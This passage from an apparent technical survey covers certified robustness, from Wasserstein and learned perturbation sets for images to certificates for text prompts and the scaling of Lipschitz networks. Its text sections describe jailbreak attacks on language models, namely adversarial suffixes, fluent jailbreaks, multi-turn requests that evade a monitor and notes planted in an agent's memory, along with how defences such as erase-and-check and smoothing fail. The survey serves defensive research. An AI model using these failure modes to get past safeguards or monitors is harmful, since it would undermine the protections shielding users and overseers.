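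It is unclear how much of this is due to the method. Levine and Feizi found that, for the median image, attacks needed changes about a hundred times larger than the certified radius to fool the smoothed MNIST classifier, so either the certificate is very loose or the attacks are weak. They call for work on both. Against larger attacks, their classifier did worse than an adversarially trained classifier from other researchers. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) reports a test of the same defence on sequences of measurements. The defence helped somewhat against small attacks, but was not reasonably effective against two examples at a distance of about 0.06.

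Even with a better certificate, a larger Wasserstein ball may contain changes that alter the correct label. A ball wide enough to include a one-pixel shift of the whole digit also lets an attacker move a tenth of the brightness by ten pixels, which may be enough to close the top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. Wasserstein distance ranks shifts more sensibly than ℓ2 does, but it does not depend on which strokes distinguish one digit from another.

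### Wasserstein balls around a whole data set

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) applies the same distance to the distribution that the data come from, which gives a different guarantee. Here the distance measures how far whole pictures move within the space of possible inputs, rather than how far brightness moves within one picture. The certificate limits the average loss, a measure of error, under every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original.

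Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of changing an example z₀ into z, for instance the squared ℓ2 distance. For any price γ ≥ 0, the worst average loss is at most

γρ + average over z₀ of max over z [ loss(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ].

In the bracket, an attacker incurs a penalty of γ for each unit of change and alters an example only if the extra loss exceeds the penalty. Choosing the best γ makes the bound exact. The maximum is easy to compute if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, because the bracket then has a single peak. A large γ corresponds to a small ρ, which is why Sinha and colleagues guarantee only small to moderate robustness. Their method also needs smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, because finding the maximum with ReLU is NP-hard. Training took five to ten times as long as usual.

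When the average squared distance is limited to ρ = 0.01, an attacker may move every picture by 0.1, or leave 99% of them alone and move the rest by 1. The certificate covers both attacks but guarantees nothing about any particular picture. It is therefore useful to a designer who expects conditions to drift after deployment and cares about the overall error rate, but not to someone who needs to know whether one decision is safe.

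### Sets produced by a generative model

Changes to an image such as fog, evening light or a turned head have no simple formula, but examples of them are easy to collect. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses such examples to learn the set of changes.

Their method starts from pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered. An encoder network summarises the alteration as a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and a decoder network g reconstructs the altered picture from the clean picture and the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution, so that most of them lie within a known distance of its centre. The set of changes for a picture x is then

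S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

This set is a norm ball in the space of codes, so existing methods work on it with little change. For example, randomized smoothing adds noise to the code instead of the pixels.

Wong and Kolter judge such a set by two tests. A real altered picture should lie close to some member of the set, and the set should assign realistic alterations a high probability. They prove that a decoder meets both tests if it is trained well enough. They also trained a classifier against worst-case codes for twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital damage on CIFAR-10. Under attacks limited to the median radius of the codes for real damage, it classified 66.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 37.2% for a classifier trained directly on the damaged pictures and 17.8% for an ordinary one.

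A real damaged picture can be close to a member of the set without belonging to it. The average gap between a real damaged picture and its nearest match in the set was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual, the corresponding ℓ2 distance is about 3.9, or 28 times the standard certified radius for CIFAR-10. A certificate over S(x) therefore covers a good imitation of the foggy photograph but does not strictly cover the photograph itself.

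### Passing bounds through decoder and classifier

To certify a classifier over a learned set, a verifier treats the decoder and the classifier as one deeper network whose input is the code. Working layer by layer, it uses bounds on the code to compute bounds on the picture and then on the class scores. The difficulty is the shape of the set of pictures the decoder produces. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, consider a decoder that turns a head from left to right as the code moves along a straight line. Most scalable verifiers enclose the resulting pictures in a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region must therefore contain the pixel-by-pixel average of the first and last pictures, which looks like a double exposure of two faces. The proof fails because the verifier has to account for this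 average, even though it is not one of the pictures being certified.

Mirman and colleagues track the line itself through the network. A linear layer turns a straight segment into another. A ReLU layer bends it wherever one of the values crosses zero, so the verifier cuts the segment at those points and continues with straight pieces. The number of pieces can grow very quickly. To limit it, the verifier encloses runs of short neighbouring pieces in boxes and applies interval arithmetic to the boxes, while tracking the longer pieces exactly.

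The method worked on a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a 24,676-neuron network that detects 40 facial attributes. For one photograph, the verifier proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed constant as the code moved in the direction that adds a moustache. The detector's output for "no beard" stayed constant on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. This is impressively precise but hard to interpret. Either the detector confuses moustaches with beards, or the decoder adds some beard along with the moustache, and the proof does not show which.

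*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) extended the approach to weather, artistic style and facial changes such as closing the eyes. It reorganises the space of codes so that each kind of change has its own direction, independent of the others, and pictures change continuously along it. All versions of a picture under one kind of change then lie on a single line segment, which makes complete verification possible with computation that grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

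A segment describes one change at a time. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) verified whole balls of codes, using decoders that had learned changes such as fog, blur and contrast. Many image generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and most exact verifiers cannot handle its curve. The paper's method encloses the curve between straight lines and tries to prove the property. If this produces a counterexample, the program checks it against the true curve. The search ends if the counterexample is real; otherwise, the program tightens the lines around that point and tries again.

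Latent-space verification is still small in scale. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The generator takes the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays near the intended distance while all five inputs vary within small ranges. A successful proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but not that either is consistent with real camera images.

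### Pictures that the decoder cannot produce

These proofs cover only pictures that the decoder can produce. Because the decoder takes five input numbers, its pictures form at most a five-dimensional surface in a space with thousands of dimensions, so nearly every picture in even the smallest pixel ball lies off that surface. A classifier can be certified for every degree of fog the decoder can produce and still fail when someone adds faint noise to a foggy picture. The proofs also don't cover real fog that looks unlike the training examples.

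The decoder may also produce pictures that do not belong in the set. If a code within the ball erases the object or turns it into something else, a certificate still requires the classifier to keep the old label, which is the invariance error again. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the point. Both describe failed proofs as some compensation, because a person can look at the counterexample, decide whether the classifier or the decoder is at fault, and train a bad decoder on more data. A successful proof provides no picture that could reveal a fault in the decoder.

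Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, came closest to certifying robustness to changes of meaning. They used generators whose internal code includes recognisable attributes. They added noise to the code to certify an ℓ2 radius, and switched attributes at random to certify how many could change without changing the classifier's answer. On a ten-class data set of animals and vehicles, the smoothed classifiers' accuracy was 100% at every level of code noise they tried.

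That result is weaker than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues tested only generated pictures on which two classifiers already agreed, and took the shared answer as the correct label. They acknowledge that real pictures outside the generator's range may give different results. On their other data set, which contains 200 species of bird, the certificates cover changes to attributes such as wing colour. These attributes often distinguish one species from another, so a classifier whose answer stays the same when many of them are switched may not be using the evidence it should.

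### What has to be trusted

Anyone can check the definition of an ℓ2 ball or a Wasserstein ball, and it doesn't depend on training data, but these sets poorly match human judgement of what counts as the same picture. A set defined by a decoder trained on real fog matches much better. However, the decoder's weights are then part of the theorem's statement, so a reader can only find out what has been proved by testing what the decoder produces. In general, sets that match human judgement more closely make the proof depend more on a learned component that nobody has proved correct.

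LipSim shows that a learned component does not always weaken a proof. Its Lipschitz bound follows from the architecture and holds for any weights, so the certificate would remain true even if bad training made the distance useless. However, the bound is stated in terms of ℓ2 changes. This fits the view of Mangal and colleagues, who think that semantic similarity cannot be formalised and call ℓp robustness the bedrock for other kinds of robustness. Learned sets partly fit this view too, since their certificates also begin with a norm ball, though in a different space.

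An untested gap in a decoder matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs than when they occur naturally. If the decoder reproduces a large, representative sample of foggy photographs well, a certificate over its output is reasonable evidence about driving in fog, and better targeted than a certificate for a pixel radius. But good average coverage is little protection against an attacker who searches for the cases the decoder misses. The certificate removes the need to trust tests of the classifier, but it relies on tests of the decoder, which are the kind of empirical evidence that certification was meant to replace. Any proof about a language model that relied on a learned definition of harm would likewise depend on tests of that definition.

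## Certificates for changes to text prompts

The smallest possible edit to text replaces, adds or removes a whole symbol, so text has no equivalent of a faint change to a pixel. Certificates are still possible because Brau and colleagues' definition works with any distance between inputs. But researchers have to choose a new set of changes, and they have mainly tried four such sets.

| Changes the certificate covers | Attacks inside the set | Attacks outside the set |
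|---|---|---|
| Each word may become any word on its own list | Swapped synonyms, listed misspellings | Anything that adds or removes words |
| Up to k characters replaced, added or removed | Typing errors, a few disguised letters | Added sentences, rewording |
| Up to d tokens added at the end | A machine-made suffix of at most d tokens | Changes to the request itself |
| Token embeddings moved by up to ε | Small direct changes by someone who runs the model | Typed changes to tokens with distant embeddings |

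None of these sets contains role-play, a complete rewording, or a request that the attacker spreads over several messages.

### Word lists and embedding balls

If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, the sentence has 6^20 possible versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Bound propagation can cover them all in one pass. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. For each position, the certifier computes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its substitutes, then passes the boxes through the network.

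*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why the lists have to be short. If any character may appear at any position, the boxes together contain every text of the same length as the input, and no classifier gives all of those the same label. Boxes also need an input of fixed length, so they can't cover insertions or deletions. Researchers have extended word-list certificates to transformers and can compute the exact worst case for a single attention head, but an attacker has no reason to use only the words on the defender's list.

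The closest text equivalent of the norm ball is a ball around the prompt's embeddings. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that applies to it, although the paper is about estimating word probabilities and involves no attacker. A transformer condenses the text so far into one vector and scores each possible next word by multiplying that vector by the word's embedding. If the vector moves by a distance D, no score changes by more than L · D, where L is the length of the longest word embedding, so no next word's log-probability changes by more than 2 · L · D. A certificate for prompts also needs a limit on how far the vector moves when the prompt changes, which requires a Lipschitz bound for the whole transformer. Most points in an embedding ball also don't correspond to any text,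 so a proof over the ball has to cover many inputs that nobody can type.

### A Lipschitz bound for edit distance

Levenshtein distance is the minimum number of character replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived a margin certificate for it. Their network gives each character an embedding of 150 numbers, slides a window, usually ten characters wide, along the text, and computes 100 numbers at each position. It then applies a ReLU, adds the results over all positions, and multiplies the total by a weight matrix to get the class scores.

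An insertion makes the text longer, so ordinary norms cannot compare the layers' values before and after. The group uses an edit distance for lists of vectors instead. Replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. The argument follows a single edit through the network:

1. The edit moves the list of embeddings by at most M_E, which is the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger.
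2. The window multiplies the character at each of its ten places by a separate matrix. According to the paper, this stretches distances by at most M_C, the sum of the ten matrices' largest stretching factors. ReLU does not stretch them further.
3. Adding up the positions cannot increase the distance.
4. The gap between the scores of class y and a rival z changes by at most ‖w_y − w_z‖ times the change in the total, where w_y and w_z are the weights for the two classes.

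The gap therefore changes by at most G = ‖w_y − w_z‖ · M_C · M_E per edit. If the gap starts at m, the certificate covers m / G edits, rounded down. The radius is the smallest such number over all rivals. The network keeps G at or below 1 by dividing each layer by its own constant, so if the smallest gap is 2.7, the certificate covers at least two edits.

On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, the best network classified 74.80% of texts correctly. It certified 38.80% against one edit and 13.93% against two. On a fake-news data set, one version certified about 4% of articles against ten edits. Each AG-News certificate took about a hundredth of a second. Testing every possible single edit took 29 seconds per text, because one text can have more than 85,000 such edits.

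These networks are very small. The window's matrices hold 150,000 weights in a single layer, and adding layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy. The constraint also lowers ordinary accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, an unconstrained network reached 87.2% accuracy with no certificates, while the constrained one reached 66.6%, with 7.2% certified accuracy against one edit.

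The published proof also has an error in Step 2, which holds for replacements but not for insertions and deletions, because these can change every window that spans the edit. For example, an alphabet could have two letters with embeddings +1 and −1, and a ten-character window could subtract its last character from its first. In a long text that alternates between the letters, every other window produces a 2. Inserting one letter in the middle lowers the total by 8, but M_E and M_C are both 2, so the formula gives a maximum change of only 4.

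For a ten-character window, a corrected constant is at most six times as large, so a reported radius of six still guarantees robustness to one edit. In one version of the network, about 16% of the fake-news articles had a reported radius of at least six. The error may have had little effect on the AG-News figure for one edit. Exhaustive testing, which certificates are meant to make unnecessary, found that 62.07% of texts kept their correct label under every possible single edit, far more than the 38.80% with certificates.

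Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not claim that the method covers transformers. They cite the missing Lipschitz constant of self-attention and also the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A one-character edit can change where the splits fall, so a limit on changed characters does not directly give a limit on changed tokens. One or two characters is also very little compared with known attacks, which may add 20 tokens, although a single edit can still change a prompt's meaning by turning "now" into "not".

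### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a narrower property over a larger set of changes. It defends against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, usually gibberish found by a search algorithm. Suffixes of only 20 tokens had succeeded up to 84% of the time, even against models whose internals the attackers could not see.

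Erase-and-check uses a safety filter that labels a text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a request P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so if the filter labels P harmful by itself, the procedure also rejects P with the suffix. The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose the suffix or on how the filter works.

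The certificate guarantees that a detected harmful request stays detected, but not that a safe prompt stays labeled safe, which matters less because users seldom want the model to refuse their safe prompts. The procedure can therefore label a prompt harmful when just one of its shortened versions is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could never certify a suffix longer than d/2 tokens.

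Certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2, a language model instructed to act as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the task. With Llama 2 and d = 20, the procedure also labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. If the filter misses a harmful request in its plain form, the certificate gives no protection. The certificate also covers only the filter's decision, so limiting the probability that the model itself writes something harmful requires other methods.

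The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The counts below are for a received prompt of 100 tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| At the end, up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| In one block anywhere, up to 20 tokens | 1,811 |
| In two blocks anywhere, up to 20 tokens each | More than a million |
| Scattered anywhere, up to 20 tokens | About 7 × 10^20 |

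To cover one block of up to 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt, the procedure must try 1,810 blocks (100 of one token, 99 of two, and so on down to 81 of twenty), plus the whole prompt. A 10,000-token prompt would need about 200,000 calls. The test prompts averaged only about 15 tokens, but checking for six scattered tokens still took 28 seconds per prompt with the small classifier. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so the faster versions covered the attacks of the time.

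Extra calls to the filter also cause false alarms, because each call is another chance to flag a harmless fragment. Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt, and the experiments only covered blocks of up to 12 tokens.

### Smoothing over text

Randomized smoothing for text hides or deletes random parts of the input instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose that an attacker changes some tokens, and let ρ be the probability that a random copy leaves out all the changed ones. Such a copy looks the same as a copy of the original, so the attack can shift at most a share 1 − ρ of the vote. If the winning class had a share p of the vote on the original text, it keeps its majority as long as

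p > 3/2 − ρ.

Since p is at most 1, a certificate needs ρ above one half. If each token disappears with probability 0.9, the classifier has only about a tenth of the text to work from, and ρ is 0.9^r for r changes. Even a unanimous vote then certifies at most six changes, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48.

*RS-Del* (2023) derives this rule for random deletion. Random deletion also handles insertions, because a copy can lose the inserted tokens and match a copy of the shorter original. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the approach to text classification. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to classifiers built on large language models, but it masks tokens instead of deleting them and covers only replacements.

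Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared random deletion with their Lipschitz method for certifying texts against one edit. On AG-News, random deletion certified 4.60% of texts, while the Lipschitz method certified 38.80%. Random deletion did better on SST-2, with 22.40% against 14.57%. The comparison favours the Lipschitz method because both methods used networks trained for it, and smoothing methods such as random deletion usually need a classifier trained on incomplete text.

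*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides that training for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In its method, called certified semantic smoothing, the model judges many copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of the user's tokens hidden, and the majority judgment is used. The method assumes that the attacker can replace only a limited number of the user's tokens and cannot alter the application's fixed template. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the user's text.

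That radius cannot be right. The theorem requires only p > 1 − ρ, but its proof supports only the stricter condition p > 3/2 − ρ. With one changed token and 70% of the text kept, ρ is 0.3, so p would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible. For example, one changed token can flip the vote if the model errs whenever it sees a particular word, because that word appears in 70% of the copies. Under the correct condition, hiding 90% of the tokens allows at most six changes. At that setting, the model scored 34.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68.3% with 10% hidden. The method may still be useful, because it reduced the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, and this measurement does not depend on the theorem.

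Other smoothing defences make assumptions about the attack itself. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) sets out what several of them require. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. Its guarantee assumes that a limited number of character changes will break the attack. A vote over ten copies stops the attack more than 99% of the time if the changes break it in 80% of copies, but only about 3% of the time if they break it in 20%. An earlier defence, also called semantic smoothing, paraphrases, summarises or translates each copy. It relies on the new wording to break the attack, and its designers make no formal claim.

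### Prompts written from scratch

Every certificate above measures changes from some original text. For a word list or an edit distance, the original is the text before the attacker altered it. For erase-and-check, it is the plain harmful request. A prompt has no such original when a chatbot's user writes all of it and works the harmful purpose into a story or a professional scenario. Removing a few words then does not leave a plain request for the filter to recognise. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the harmful request itself as future work.

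Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and ran them on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average. With erase-and-check, the rate was 13.16%, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The erased versions of any one prompt were either all safe or all unsafe, so erasing text added no information. The rate was 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 16.00% with the paraphrasing defence.

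These averages depend mostly on two models, because the other four refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Deeper erasure had no effect, which is stronger evidence because the theorem's assumption would predict it for prompts with no removable part. When attackers instead spread a request over four messages, they succeeded 42.10% of the time, even with a monitor checking the conversation, and every model failed in some cases.

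A certifier can still draw a ball around the attacker's finished prompt, but the proof shows only that slightly different jailbreaks get the same verdict. A more relevant set would contain every way of making the same request. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) approximates such a set for filters that check a model's answers. One language model writes paraphrases of an answer, another discards those that change its meaning, and training makes the filter's verdicts more consistent across the rest. This produces test results without a certificate. A program could easily prove a result for the listed paraphrases by checking each one, but an attacker can write a paraphrase that is not on the list.

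An original does exist when the attacker controls only part of the input. *SMSR* (2026) considers an agent that stores notes after each session and retrieves the most relevant ones later, possibly for a different user. The attacker can plant a limited number of notes, which may say anything. The original is the same memory without the planted notes, and smoothing over random subsets of the retrieved notes can certify the result. Whether the limit is realistic depends on who can write to the memory, since an attacker who can open unlimited sessions may be able to exceed it.

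## How far certified accuracy has scaled

Most proofs about text prompts use either very small networks or many runs of a larger one. Image classification has a longer record, which shows how certified accuracy changed as researchers built bigger networks and trained them on more data. The most common test is CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and the networks tested on it usually have a built-in Lipschitz bound. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compiled the figures below in *LipNeXt*. Each name refers to a different way of keeping the bound small.

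| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| LOT (2022) | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
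| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated training pictures | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

From the first row to the last, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 20.3 points and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by 18.1 points. The share of pictures classified correctly but not certified fell only from 13.2% to 11.0%, so most of the progress came from networks that classify better despite the constraint.

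The record also depends on the radius. At 108/255, AOL reached 49.0% certified accuracy in 2022, and no later network in the table has matched that without training on generated pictures. AOL's accuracy on unaltered pictures was low because training for large margins reduces it.

The newer designs account for less of the rise than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues also reproduce a comparison in which every network was trained on generated images. Networks with 68 million parameters reached 77.7% with the 2021 Cayley method and 78.3% with BRONet's method, so most of the improvement over the original 61.4% must have come from data, size and training technique.

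### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its pictures are larger, so the same radius gives a weaker guarantee. A 224 × 224 picture, the usual size, has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10. A change of 36/255, spread evenly, moves each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. A change of 1 moves each value by about 0.66 of a level, roughly as much as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. The closest ImageNet counterpart to LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is therefore its 22.4% at radius 1.

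| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Accuracy, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy, trained for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
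| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a point higher than that of a BRONet with 1/23 as many parameters, although BRONet's training used generated images. At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8.2 points. Accuracy on unaltered images is still poor in both cases compared with ordinary classifiers, which passed 75% on ImageNet about ten years ago.

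### How LipNeXt reached two billion parameters

Most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) observed that the best of these networks tended to underfit, meaning they struggled to learn even their training data.

One obstacle was the amount of computation that orthogonal matrices require. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so a layer that uses one has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The layer also preserves the distances between inputs, which makes large margins easier to reach. However, an ordinary training step adds a correction to the matrix, which usually leaves it no longer orthogonal. Many earlier designs avoided this by recomputing each matrix from free parameters at every step, using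 a computationally intensive operation such as a matrix inverse.

LipNeXt multiplies where an ordinary optimiser adds. From the gradient it computes a matrix A that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped, and replaces the weight matrix X with

X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For any such A, exp(A) is orthogonal, so the product is too. The full series is slow to compute, but large networks train in small steps, so A is small and the first few terms are enough. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt stops after A²/2. Multiplying this shortened series by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4 instead of I, so one step stretches vectors by less than one part in a million if the size of A is below 0.05.

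Such errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. At regular intervals it also moves the weights halfway back to their earlier values, which steadies the training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just under one point.

The second change was to remove convolution, the usual way image networks combine neighbouring pixels. A convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps flips the sign of its values.

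This is because an operation that preserves distances must also preserve right angles. Two pictures with one lit pixel each, in different places, are at right angles as vectors. The convolution turns each lit pixel into a copy of its pattern of weights. If the pattern has several non-zero weights, we can place the pixels so that the copies overlap at a single point, where the first non-zero weight of one meets the last non-zero weight of the other. The product of those weights is not zero, so the results are not at right angles. The convolution can therefore have only one non-zero weight. The argument only works if the picture is much wider than the pattern. The published theorem omits that condition and is false without it. For example, in a row of three pixels that wraps around, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve distances.

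LipNeXt therefore uses shifts alone. Each layer shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, split evenly between the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Learned orthogonal matrices mix the channels between shifts, so information gradually spreads across the image. On CIFAR-10, the standard design reached 73.2% certified accuracy, compared with 67.4% when every channel was shifted and 53.6% without shifts.

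The remaining computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which trains stably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that current chips process quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format, and BRONet needs complex numbers at higher precision. One pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt on eight H100 processors and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth of the parameters.

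Low precision also makes the certificates less secure. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program. The program used exact arithmetic, but the network rounded its numbers as it ran. An attacker who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test pictures at standard radii. In bfloat16, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%, compared with less than one part in ten million in the common 32-bit format. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of LipNeXt's bound depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's solution is to compute a separate limit on how much rounding can change the outputs for any input in the ball. Without such a limit, LipNeXt's certified accuracies, strictly speaking, apply only to an idealised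 network that never rounds.

### What each doubling of parameters added

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy at radius 1, using 400 randomly selected ImageNet classes. Each layer has two square matrices, so making the network about 1.4 times wider doubles its parameters. These are the results for 32 layers.

| Width | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified at radius 1 |
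|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | About 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Certified accuracy rose by 7.1 points over four doublings, or about 1.8 points each, with no sign of slowing. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy was 22.4% with 8 layers, 24.7% with 16, 26.2% with 32, 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. Among billion-parameter networks of different shapes, the one with 32 layers did best, but the worst was only 1.4 points behind.

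The paper reports two certified accuracies for the same network, which has 128 layers and a width of 2,048. The figure is 26.8% in the depth experiment and 28.9% in the comparison of shapes. The paper does not explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from a doubling, so the slope is uncertain.

On the full ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at radius 1. If every doubling added 1.775 points, the number of doublings needed to reach 50% would be

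(50 − 22.4) / 1.775 ≈ 15.5,

or 16 in whole doublings. Sixteen doublings multiply the size by 65,536, which gives about 130 trillion parameters. At the training speed reported for the two-billion-parameter network, one pass through ImageNet would take more than two years on eight processors.

This calculation shows how shallow the slope is, but it is not a forecast. The slope comes from an easier task with 400 classes. On all 1,000 classes, only one doubling has been measured. It added 1.3 points, and at that rate reaching 50% certified accuracy would take more than 21 doublings. The trend also can't stay linear indefinitely, because certified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, which is now 41.0%. The number of training images was also constant, and larger networks eventually overfit. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 43.3% certified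 accuracy at radius 108/255, compared with 45.9% for the 64-million-parameter version.

Changes other than increasing model size could make progress much faster. Training on generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points at a radius of 36/255 with no increase in model size, while the last doubling of LipNeXt's size added 0.9 points at the same radius.

### How much data robustness needs

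Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same amount of computation for each. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. This trend held for both designs they tried, though the gains must shrink as accuracy nears 100%, as they did on MNIST. Adding computation without adding data helped much less.

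They also proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their example, each input has d − 1 large coordinates, all +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The label also depends on the large coordinates, but through an arbitrary table with 2^(d−1) entries. An ordinary learner reads the tiny coordinate and is always right. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a very small change, so a robust learner has to know the table. From n examples it learns at most n entries, and for the others it can only guess. Averaged over all possible tables, its error under attack is at least

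1/2 − n/2^d.

With 1,024 examples and d = 17, that is 49.2%, hardly better than tossing a coin, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same property. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its pictures vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. Small changes to a picture can easily overwrite this remainder, but an ordinary network still used it to classify about 85% of test pictures correctly. When Prach and Lampert put back only the 16 strongest directions, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but a robust one reached only 35% certified accuracy.

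Prach and Lampert's networks had enough capacity for the data. One 1-Lipschitz network learned to certify nearly every training image at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. This seems to conflict with the underfitting that *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* describes. Training time may explain part of the difference, since their networks went through the data 3,000 times. Capacity may also matter more on ImageNet, where LipNeXt improved when only its size increased.

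Real pictures with labels are expensive, so researchers often add pictures from a generative model. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested this on four kinds of Lipschitz-bounded network in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. Their generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's own training pictures, so it added no outside information. The gains reached 5.3 points, with little further improvement beyond a million generated pictures at any network size. The best LOT network gained 4.7 points from five million generated pictures, a hundred times the size of the real training set. Prach and Lampert estimate that doubling the real data once would produce as large a gain.

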